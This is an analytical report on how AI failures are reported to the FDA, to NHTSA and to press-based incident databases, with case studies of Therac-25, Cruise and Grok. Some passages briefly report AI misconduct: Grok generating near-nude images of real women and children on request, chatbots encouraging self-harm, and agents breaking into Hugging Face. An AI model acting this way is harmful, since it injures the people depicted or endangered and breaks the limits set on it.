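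MAUDE does record some wrong outputs. Most reports about the bacteria machine concern misidentified microbes, often because of gaps in the library of profiles it compares samples with. A laboratory can presumably discover such a mistake by running another test. Mistakes in reading scans may be harder to catch. Radiology accounts for 956 of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's list, but neither of the two products that dominate the reports is for radiology.

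Ren and colleagues also searched the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries when they correct a device. Of the 903 devices, 36 had a problem recorded only in MAUDE, 25 only in the European notices, and 16 in both. An analyst using both sources would have found 77 devices with problems, compared with 52 in MAUDE alone. This is evidence that people miss problems when they search only one collection, although these collections are separated by country, not by sector. The comparison also slightly overstates the notices' value as warnings, because a manufacturer already knows about a problem by the time it publishes a notice.

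The other 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that manufacturers recalled, appeared in neither source. Joining the American and European records would therefore have given no warning for about half of the recalled devices. Manufacturers may have found those faults through their own testing, or the researchers' search by name may have missed some reports.

Of the 77 devices with problems, 38 had at least one classified as a software problem and 26 had at least one classified as a problem with the output. The software category covers ordinary programs as well as AI, so a frozen screen and a badly trained model can be recorded under the same heading.

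### Faults that no single report can show

Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That result alone doesn't show a malfunction, because the device also gave a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. Babic and colleagues extend the example to 100 patients who all receive the 80% estimate, though only 30 have the disease. If the device were accurate, about 20 would be healthy, but 70 are. The device is badly wrong, yet each of the 70 results looks acceptable by itself, and the FDA's form covers only one event at a time.

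Drift has the same effect. A model may get worse because its patients or the link between symptoms and disease change, for instance when a hospital in California adopts a tool developed on patients in New York. No single day's result can be identified as the failure. The same is true of bias, as with the imaging tool that missed more tumours in patients from one ethnic minority.

When a doctor accepts an AI tool's wrong output, the error may never be reported. If the tool overlooks a tumour and the radiologist agrees, the scan is recorded as normal with the approval of both, and there is nothing to report unless someone later reviews it. Useless tools may also go unreported because, as Babic and colleagues point out, doctors may just ignore them, and hardly anyone thinks of that as a reportable malfunction.

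The reports that regulators do receive about AI devices are less complete than those about other devices. In Babic and colleagues' sample, 32% had no date for the event, compared with 21.9% for devices generally, and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation, compared with 12.7%. None gave the location. Missing locations matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works in one hospital can fail in another. Some manufacturers tried to find the missing information but couldn't. In one case, the user of a blood-sugar monitor refused to help the company investigate.

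Reports about an AI product should be easier to interpret when they can be compared with reports from before the company added AI. In 2021, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In roughly the three years before the announcement, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, according to Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026), a republished Reuters story.

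But surgeons may also have used TruDi much more often by then, and the counts don't include how many operations were performed. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* adds that FDA reports are not meant to establish causes, so AI's role is unclear. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. TruDi's current owner replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. An investigator could test the two explanations by running the old and new software on the same recorded operations, if anyone kept the recordings.

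Babic and colleagues recommend that manufacturers report every three months on changes to a device's training data and conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. They acknowledge that these conditions can change without the manufacturer knowing.

### The merged FDA system

The FDA's combined database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), replaced the agency's drug, vaccine and animal-product systems when it opened in March 2026. The old databases cost about $37 million a year to run, according to the ASCO Post, a cancer-medicine newspaper. The FDA scheduled AEMS to replace MAUDE, its device database, in May, but the catheter researchers downloaded device reports up to August under the MAUDE name. The change was therefore probably incomplete in the summer, at least for outsiders.

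Merging the databases could help with failures that involve both a drug and a device. If software recommends too much insulin, one nurse might report the insulin and another the software. Those reports would previously have gone to separate databases, but an analyst could find both in the new one if the first nurse mentioned the software. The FDA says the platform will standardise data, but a standard form helps with drift or bias only if it collects results from many patients, and there is no sign that the FDA has added a question about them.

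### Crash reports on automated driving

NHTSA designed its reporting system for automated driving from the start. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, applies only to the companies it names, currently 106 carmakers, software and equipment suppliers, and operators of driverless vehicles. It covers both Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human supervises, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving, at least under some conditions.

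Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash if the technology was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it or during it. The deadline depends on what happened:

- five days after the company learns of the crash, if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- also five days if an automated driving system was on and a tow truck had to remove a vehicle
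- the 15th of the following month, for less serious crashes with an automated driving system that caused more than $1,000 of damage, or less damage if the vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved

A newspaper article, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint is enough to start the period in which a company must report an incident, even if the company has not confirmed the facts. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

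NHTSA's 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June, dropped a one-day deadline, the duty to file a monthly report when there was nothing to report, and the duty to report most minor damage to driverless cars hit by another vehicle. When several companies share responsibility for a vehicle, usually only one now has to report, which should reduce duplicates. NHTSA tries to link the duplicates it receives by giving reports of the same crash a common number.

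NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the agency will receive about 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 systems and 5,425 for automated driving systems. The agency says the Level 2 estimate matches what it has been receiving. If both estimates are right, NHTSA gets more than nine times as many initial crash reports in one year as the number of reports Babic and colleagues found for AI medical devices over fourteen years. This comparison doesn't show whether cars are more dangerous than medical AI, because the numbers of users and the reporting rules are so different.

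Some people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted more data, such as total mileage or near misses. NHTSA refused, mainly because of the burden on companies. It regards the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

### How NHTSA found the Autopilot pattern

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and maintains a set speed or distance from the vehicle ahead. NHTSA opened its first investigation after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. It extended the investigation in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

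NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes two batches of evidence. For 446 crashes between early 2018 and August 2022, investigators analyzed the cars' camera video, data recorders and logs in detail. The other 510 crashes came from reports under the Standing General Order and covered the following year. For those, investigators relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some.

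Investigators set aside about half the crashes, for example because the other driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. They had too little information to judge 131. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard
- 145 in which the car lost its grip on a slippery road
- 111 in which the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to

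The first group included 13 fatal crashes. Investigators could work out how long the danger had been visible in 109 of the group's crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 where it was visible for at least ten. They could study the driver's reaction in 135 crashes, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, so those requirements were evidently too weak.

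NHTSA then compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems. If a Tesla driver turned the wheel, the automatic steering resisted and then switched off, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its more than two million cars with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings. When NHTSA closed the case, it opened another to find out whether the remedy worked.

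NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary, lists the sources of its records on the 467 relevant crashes. Only 12 crashes appeared in owners' complaints to the agency. Tesla supplied records of 259, its routine reports of deaths and injuries included 10, and 421 came from reports under the Standing General Order or from the press. These add up to 702 records, so counting each as a separate crash would have overstated the total by half. NHTSA could remove the duplicates because it had all the records.

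However, investigators were already looking at Autopilot when most of the reports required by the order arrived, and the detailed evidence came from earlier crashes. The later reports led to similar conclusions and showed that the problem was continuing. A good reporting form helped NHTSA, and so did its power to demand video and logs.

### Missing miles and uneven data

NHTSA could not calculate how often cars crashed with Autopilot on. The Standing General Order does not ask companies how many vehicles they have on the road or how far they travel. Tesla collected mileage from its cars, but it did not know about every crash. Its cars generally sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device had fired, and in 2021 airbags opened in only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded. A damaged antenna or a weak mobile signal could also stop the data from reaching Tesla.

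Comparing makers was harder still, because most of the other companies that NHTSA questioned learned of crashes mainly from customers, who might not mention that driver assistance was on. Suppose two makers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes, but the first maker learns of 80 and the second learns of 20. The first will report four times as many, even though its cars are no more dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about these differences in reporting and about the missing mileage.

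Disproportionality analysis, which compares reports with other reports, would not necessarily have solved the problem. Reports from cars that send data automatically when an airbag deploys over-represent violent crashes, so a maker of such cars may appear to have an unusual share of them. NHTSA avoided relying on crude rates by examining what happened in each crash. If a hazard was visible for ten seconds before a crash, that is evidence that the driver was inattentive, regardless of how many miles other Teslas had driven.

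### Why NHTSA could see more than the FDA

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, a company decides whether to report a crash based on whether the software was on, without having to determine whether it caused the crash. Under the FDA's rules, someone usually has to suspect the device before a report is required. A medical equivalent of NHTSA's rule might require a report whenever doctors diagnose a cancer late and an AI tool had read an earlier scan, whether or not anyone blamed the tool. Such a rule would produce many reports about tools that were not at fault, just as NHTSA had to discard about half of its crashes.

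NHTSA's form also identifies the product better. It has fields for the vehicle's make, model, year and identification number, and for the version of the automation. Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the version from the public, but the agency still sees it. Some companies, however, have confused Level 2 systems with automated driving systems in their reports. For medical AI, researchers in some cases spent months checking names and documents just to decide which reports to count. The version matters there too, since 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates in an analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm*.

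Even with a better form, the FDA would lack some of NHTSA's advantages. A car crash is hard to overlook, and the vehicle often records what its software was doing, whereas nobody may ever notice a missed tumour. NHTSA's system also depends on companies telling the truth, which the robotaxi firm Cruise did not fully do in its first reports about a 2023 crash.

Autopilot was also an easy case because Tesla makes both the car and the software, so investigators did not have to discover that several brands shared a component. Reports filed under the order could in principle reveal a fault in a shared component, since the order names suppliers such as Bosch, Mobileye and Nvidia as well as carmakers. But a supplier usually no longer needs to report a crash that the carmaker has already reported, and a shared part may be harder to recognise from the carmaker's report alone.

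NHTSA and the FDA each collect reports only on the products they regulate, so neither can tell from its reports whether a model that failed in a car or medical device also failed in another sector, such as banking or recruitment. Most of the AI devices in the FDA studies do one narrow job, such as identifying bacteria, so a fault in one of them would be unlikely to appear in a bank's software.

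## What press-based AI incident databases can and cannot see

A few public databases collect reports of AI failures from every sector, so a hospital's problem and a bank's can appear in the same list. These databases get nearly all their material from the news.

### Four databases

| Database | How an event gets in | Who decides | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article | Human editors | 1,618 incident numbers by the end of July 2026 |
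| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) | Software scans a news feed every day | Language models | About 18,900 incidents and hazards in November 2026 |
| AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) | Anyone can submit a report | Human reviewers | 905 entries in May 2024 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The tracker copies incidents from the AIID | A language model relabels them | About 1,600 incidents |

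Sean McGregor started the AIID with aviation's safety record in mind, as Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Its editors group all reports of one event under a single incident number. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named people. Most contributors send in incident articles they come across, so the AIID depends heavily on what these 123 people happen to read.

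The OECD's monitor uses software instead. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day involve AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and each event takes the label that most of its articles received. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model classifies the new event as belonging with one of them or not. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so a story about a lawsuit months later will probably become a separate entry.

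The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew by about 34 entries a day between mid-September and mid-November 2026. Not all of them are failures. Of 16 entries from September, half were hazards, including a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. One entry combined a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with an unrelated copyright lawsuit, while Anthropic's account of how hostile groups had misused its models seems to have produced two entries a day apart.

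AIAAIC accepts controversies as well as incidents, such as the controversy over how Adobe trained its image generator. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which covers only an event that "becomes public". *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that AIAAIC and the AIID have different data fields, so anyone merging them would first have to decide which fields correspond.

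The MIT tracker labels the AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity but adds no new ones, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

### What the editors count as one incident

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) describes the cases that gave the AIID's editors the most trouble, including the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and the harm has no obvious end, since many children went into foster care. The editors also had to choose between one entry for the scandal and one for each family. The AIID has a single entry, so an analyst who counts incidents by date counts the whole scandal once.

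Some AI failures happen repeatedly. One model of car may crash many times, and press reports often lack the technical details needed to tell the crashes apart. A popular chatbot that invents facts can mislead thousands of people in the same way. For such cases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) proposed the term "variant", meaning an event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has the same causes and similar harms.

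Variants are close to what an analyst looking for a common-cause failure needs, but editors can record them only if they know that the same system was involved. The hospital, bank and recruitment products that drop the word "not" have different names and harm people in different ways, so editors would probably record their failures as three unrelated incidents, if at all. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that finds existing incidents similar in meaning to a new report. That should help editors match two articles about the same crash, but it may not link a story about penicillin to one about a refused loan, because the two have little in common.

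Some harms have no identifiable victim. YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result of the 2020 American election. This may have harmed the country, but it is hard to say that it injured any particular viewer. The AIID includes such cases, but Paeth and colleagues say they are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

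The databases' editors work from public sources, which often leave out the exact model, its settings and the number of people harmed. Sometimes nobody has these details because the operator's logs were poor or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires reports.

One set of labels in the AI Incident Database marks each technical cause as either known or only possible. These labels are probably the most useful part of the database for finding shared causes, but in 2024 they covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents.

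### Whether databases and coders agree

No study seems to have measured how many events the main databases have in common. That figure could help to estimate how many events they all miss, in the same way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch are marked. Suppose one database has 100 events, another has 60, and 30 are in both. The first contains half of the second's events, so if it also contains half of all events, there were about 200, and about 70 are in neither database.

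The overlap between databases gives a reliable estimate of the total number of incidents only if the databases find events independently. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers will share more events than chance would predict, so the estimate will be too low. *The Agent Incident Registry* comes closest to measuring this overlap. It collected 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, and found that 115 (19%) were duplicates. It warns that duplicates cannot show how many events went undisclosed, because the sources overlap and are not a random sample.

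Researchers have done more to measure whether two people label the same incident in the same way. Their usual measure, kappa, is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two people with backgrounds in AI research independently labelled ten AIID incidents. Their kappa was 0.31 for the severity of the harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU's AI Act. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but if two experts with the same documents disagree this much about severity, companies deciding whether an incident is serious enough to report under the Act's Article 73 will presumably disagree too.

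The study also tested eight language models against the labels the two experts agreed on after discussing their differences. On the AI Act's risk levels, four models did worse than chance. Clearer instructions raised the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to the level of agreement between the two experts. But the researchers had used Opus 4.6 to draft those instructions from the models' reasoning and mistakes on the same ten incidents.

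Mengesha and colleagues asked people an easier question, whether an incident matched a given description. The average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for harmful chatbot conversations. Kappa between a language model and the people was slightly higher, at 0.69 and 0.81, though only three or four people took part in each test.

### A method for turning counts into trends

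Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a rising count of incidents means that a system has become more dangerous or only that more people use it. An analyst begins by writing a monitoring question with four parts:

- the subject, meaning who or what is at risk
- the opportunity, meaning what exposes them to the harm
- the risk event, meaning the harm to count
- the timeframe

The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement, such as compulsory crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If the highest plausible figure is more than a hundred times the lowest, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains. The two trends together give one of four trajectories:

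| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence cannot show the direction of either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues treat this as a useful finding, because a government can learn from it which data to collect.

To check how firm the answer is, the analyst also gives each estimate a margin of error and runs a simulation, which draws thousands of possible values and assigns a weight to each trajectory. A harm classed as "mitigating" may still be growing in total if exposure rises faster than the harm per exposure falls.

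### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns conversations in which Americans turn to AI chatbots for support with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of these conversations in 2024 and in 2025 included a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them.

A language model searched the AI Incident Database (AIID) and found 2 matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, a sixfold increase. It also estimated how many harmful conversations each incident represented. Those estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, an increase of at least five-thousandfold.

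Almost all of that jump comes from two entries in 2025 about wider patterns. One covered OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Users had presumably shown such signs before OpenAI published a figure, but the AIID had no entry for them. The two incidents in 2024 were both individual suicides, and individual cases rose only to six of the 12 incidents in 2025. The other four were three safety tests in which researchers had drawn out harmful replies and a third entry about wider patterns, which covered a warning from the American Psychological Association.

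The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and stories about wider patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor had about ten times as many entries as the AIID at the time, yet fewer distinct cases of this kind. Part of the difference may come from the filters the researchers used to download the monitor's entries.

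Mengesha and colleagues treat all these counts as a minimum and say they point in the same direction as their main estimate. But their search procedure requires at least three matches in each period to report a trend, and the AIID had only two for 2024.

Mengesha and colleagues relied largely on OpenAI's figures for their main estimate. The company had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this share to all American chatbot users, whose number they put at about 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

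| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went badly (harm per exposure) | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues classify the problem as mitigating, with medium confidence. The simulation gave that trajectory a weight of 59%, against 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating. They conclude that each conversation had become safer while the total harm had grown. Someone who looked only at the number of incidents might instead conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

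That conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the rate of bad responses, so dividing one by the other largely cancels out any error in the number of users but leaves any error in the rate. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may hide differences, since many of the best-known suicides involve teenagers, who often use companion apps such as Character.AI.

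Three of the paper's four other examples ended in abstention: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams. The fourth, on autonomous vehicles, had the best data. Crash reports to NHTSA rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage grew faster, so reports per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. NHTSA narrowed its reporting rules in June 2025, which may account for part of that fall. The method assumes that reporting habits stay the same from one period to the next.

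### The AIID against compulsory crash reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrowed a different idea from medicine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not count infections accurately, so they acted according to the phase of the outbreak. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. No evidenced occurrence
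2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion, without effective controls
4. Endemic and unmitigated, with a persistently high rate
5. Endemic and mitigated, with controls visibly reducing the harm
6. Rare and mitigated

Abraham and colleagues needed a field with reliable official figures to test whether the AIID could reveal the right phase. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The researchers compared these reports with the AIID's incidents month by month from January 2019.

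The AIID tracked the state's collision reports poorly. It had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 reports. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late news coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers used the same rules to assign a phase to each month, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.06. The AIID's incidents also showed only two of the five points at which the pattern of collisions changed in the state's figures.

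This is the most direct evidence on whether press-based records can replace official ones, and it concerns a subject that journalists follow closely. Press-based records would presumably be less reliable for harms that attract less coverage, such as errors in lending. But the test concerns changes in frequency, and a database that is useless for measuring those may still contain the one report that reveals a new kind of failure.

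Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better than the formula. They identified Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 by reading the AIID's reports. This is weaker evidence than the statistical test, because they already knew the industry's history and had the state's figures. They also acknowledge that these events changed how many cars were on the road, not how safe the cars were.

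They then applied the model to 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official count exists. They estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used Google search data to adjust for public interest. The model put the start of a lasting rise in March 2022, about a year before the number of incidents surged. The result did not change much when they varied their assumptions. Under their rules, the period since then counted as "endemic and mitigated", but they used their own judgement and reported it as "unmitigated" because no measure had clearly reduced the harm.

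### What the press leaves out

The AIID's founder noted early on, in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), that incidents with more reports tend to be more damaging or more sensational. Mengesha and colleagues list six filters a harm must pass through to enter a database: someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the database has to pick up the report and accept it as within scope.

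Small disadvantages at each filter compound into a large one. If each of the six filters lets through 80% of one kind of harm and 50% of another, 26% of the first kind reaches the database but only 1.6% of the second, a difference of about 17 times. According to Mengesha and colleagues, events are more likely to get through if they are sudden, dramatic, obviously due to AI and reported in English. Their example of an event that would probably never appear is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having noticed the pattern.

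An editor's interests also affect which incidents a database records. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incident numbers that the AIID added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because reports about its election led Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, to search the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search also shows how many cases an editor can find in one small country by looking for them.

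Deepfakes now make up much of the record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that systems for generating video, voice or images account for around half of reported incidents, and that the share due to a system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. A rise in deepfake reports would reduce every other category's share, so this fall may not mean that the software became more reliable. In most deepfake scams the tool works as its user intends, so these cases provide little evidence about whether separate failures share a technical fault.

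The databases can also influence the press they draw on. Abraham and colleagues recount that an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

### As a substitute for joined official reports

The databases bring together failures that no single regulator would see. Atherton's roundup includes a group of 19 incidents involving false citations and other errors in formal records, from American law firms, an Indian tribunal, a South African government paper, a KPMG report and several publishers. A reader can see from the list that the same kind of failure has spread through several professions.

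It is much harder to see whether these failures share a cause. Four of the titles name a product (Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT and the legal research tool CoCounsel), but none of the four gives a model version. An engineer could not tell from the titles whether one faulty update had caused several of the errors or whether many models invent citations for similar reasons. False citations are also unusually easy to discover, because anyone can look them up. No one can check a patient's file for a missing "not" unless someone kept the original document.

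Statistical screening would not help much either. The AIID's roughly 1,600 incidents fall well short of the 5,000 reports that drug researchers recommend for most subsets of a database, and they cover subjects as different as robotaxis and fake kidnappings. The OECD's monitor is large enough, but 77 of its entries yielded only three individual cases on inspection. Mengesha and colleagues say that their framework will not identify new ways in which AI causes harm. An analyst would have to suspect that a particular model drops words before using the framework to ask how often it does.

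Official reports could supply details the press lacks, such as the model version, the logs and the number of users, if regulators asked for them on their forms. The press covers failures that nobody is legally required to report, and failures that companies would prefer not to report. The two sources therefore work better together, as they did in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, along with direct submissions that follow its common reporting framework.

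## Case reports of failures that several authorities saw in part

Press reports of AI failures seldom identify who knew about the failure earlier. Courts, regulators and researchers sometimes reconstruct that history in detail, and their accounts can show where the information stopped being passed on before others could learn from it.

### Therac-25, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. The machine was controlled by software but contained no AI. It could aim a weak electron beam at the patient, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target that turned it into X-rays. If the target was out of place, the strong beam could reach the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware locks to prevent this, but in the Therac-25 AECL relied mostly on software.

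Hospitals had only eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients at four hospitals, and at least three died as a result. Computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in a 1993 paper.

| Date | Hospital | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the machine could not have done what he suspected |
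| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Could not reproduce the fault, suspected a switch and modified it |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Ruled out both a malfunction and an operator's mistake, and said it knew of no similar injuries |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Could not reproduce the fault, and said it knew of no overdoses |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Reproduced the fault after the hospital's physicist explained how |
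| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Found a second software fault |

When AECL wrote to Yakima in February 1986, it had already investigated the overdose in Hamilton, and the patient in Marietta had sued. The hospital in Tyler received the same assurance a few weeks later and put its machine back into service. Four days later, it gave a second Tyler patient a fatal dose. AECL's staff may have failed to connect the cases rather than hidden them, but either way the company did not tell the hospitals about them.

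Regulators saw even less than AECL. The Canadian and American authorities heard about Hamilton, but the FDA did not learn of the first injuries in Marietta and Yakima until after the deaths in Tyler. American law at the time required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990.

One shared database would probably have helped, if the hospitals had reported to it and could read it. By early March 1986, three hospitals had patients with unexplained injuries from a model of which only eleven existed, which is suspicious even without a statistical test. But the staff in Marietta and Yakima were not certain that an overdose had occurred, so they might not have reported anything. All the reports would have come from one sector, so the database would have had to cover more than one country, as drug-safety databases do, but would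 not have had to combine reports from a health regulator and a bank supervisor.

The physicist in Tyler and the machine's operator found the first fault by themselves. They worked out that it appeared when the operator corrected an entry on the screen very quickly, and they repeated the steps until they could produce it at will. A regulator with six short reports and no machine to test could hardly have done that.

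A different software fault caused the January 1987 overdose, so correcting the first fault had not made the machine safe. A database that grouped reports by harm would have put all six overdoses together, whereas grouping by software fault would have split them. An analyst might then have missed that in every case the machine had no hardware lock to prevent an overdose if the software failed.

The first fault also existed in an older model, the Therac-20, where hardware locks cut the beam and the only sign was a blown fuse. A physicist in Chicago had noticed that fuses blew when students typed in odd settings, but he found out why only after he heard about Tyler. These were near misses caused by the same code in another product, but hardly anyone would think to report a blown fuse to a regulator.

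### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres.

Three regulators had a direct interest in the crash. NHTSA supervises vehicle safety nationally, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to run cars without drivers, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides who may carry passengers in them. Cruise's staff spoke to all three the next day. By then, more than a hundred employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian, according to a law firm the company hired to investigate. The staff planned to play officials a video of it, but poor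 internet connections interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left it out.

The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency. It asked for the full video, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and the Public Utilities Commission $112,500, mainly for incomplete reporting. It paid a further $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report.

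The chain broke at the third step, because Cruise reported the crash but omitted the most important part. If it had filed a single report to a shared database, the database would have held one incomplete account instead of three, and a company that deals with a single authority has only one to mislead.

Scattered reporting may even have helped in this case, since two agencies with separate knowledge of the crash compared what they knew. The DMV did not get the whole video for about ten days, and Cruise's cars stayed on the road during that time. A shared case file could have cut the delay to a day or two, if at least one agency had put a full account in it.

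All of this concerned a single crash that everyone knew about, so the DMV, unlike NHTSA with Autopilot, did not have to find a pattern in many reports.

### Grok's sexualised images, from late 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared almost undressed. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly, so any authority could see the failure without an incident report.

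Many authorities acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok around 10 January 2026. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the country's online safety law, and the European Commission followed two weeks later under the Digital Services Act. Data protection authorities in Britain and Ireland asked whether the companies had used people's photographs lawfully. Prosecutors in Paris widened an existing criminal investigation and searched X's offices in February. California's attorney general also opened an investigation in January. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) lists it next to his later action against OpenAI.

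A shared database would have added almost nothing to what these authorities knew about the failure. They still had to coordinate or act separately, and several of them questioned the same companies about the same software under laws with different tests and deadlines. X first limited the feature to paying customers and then restricted it further, but some of the blocks applied only in countries where such images are illegal, so a woman's protection could depend on where the person altering her photograph lived.

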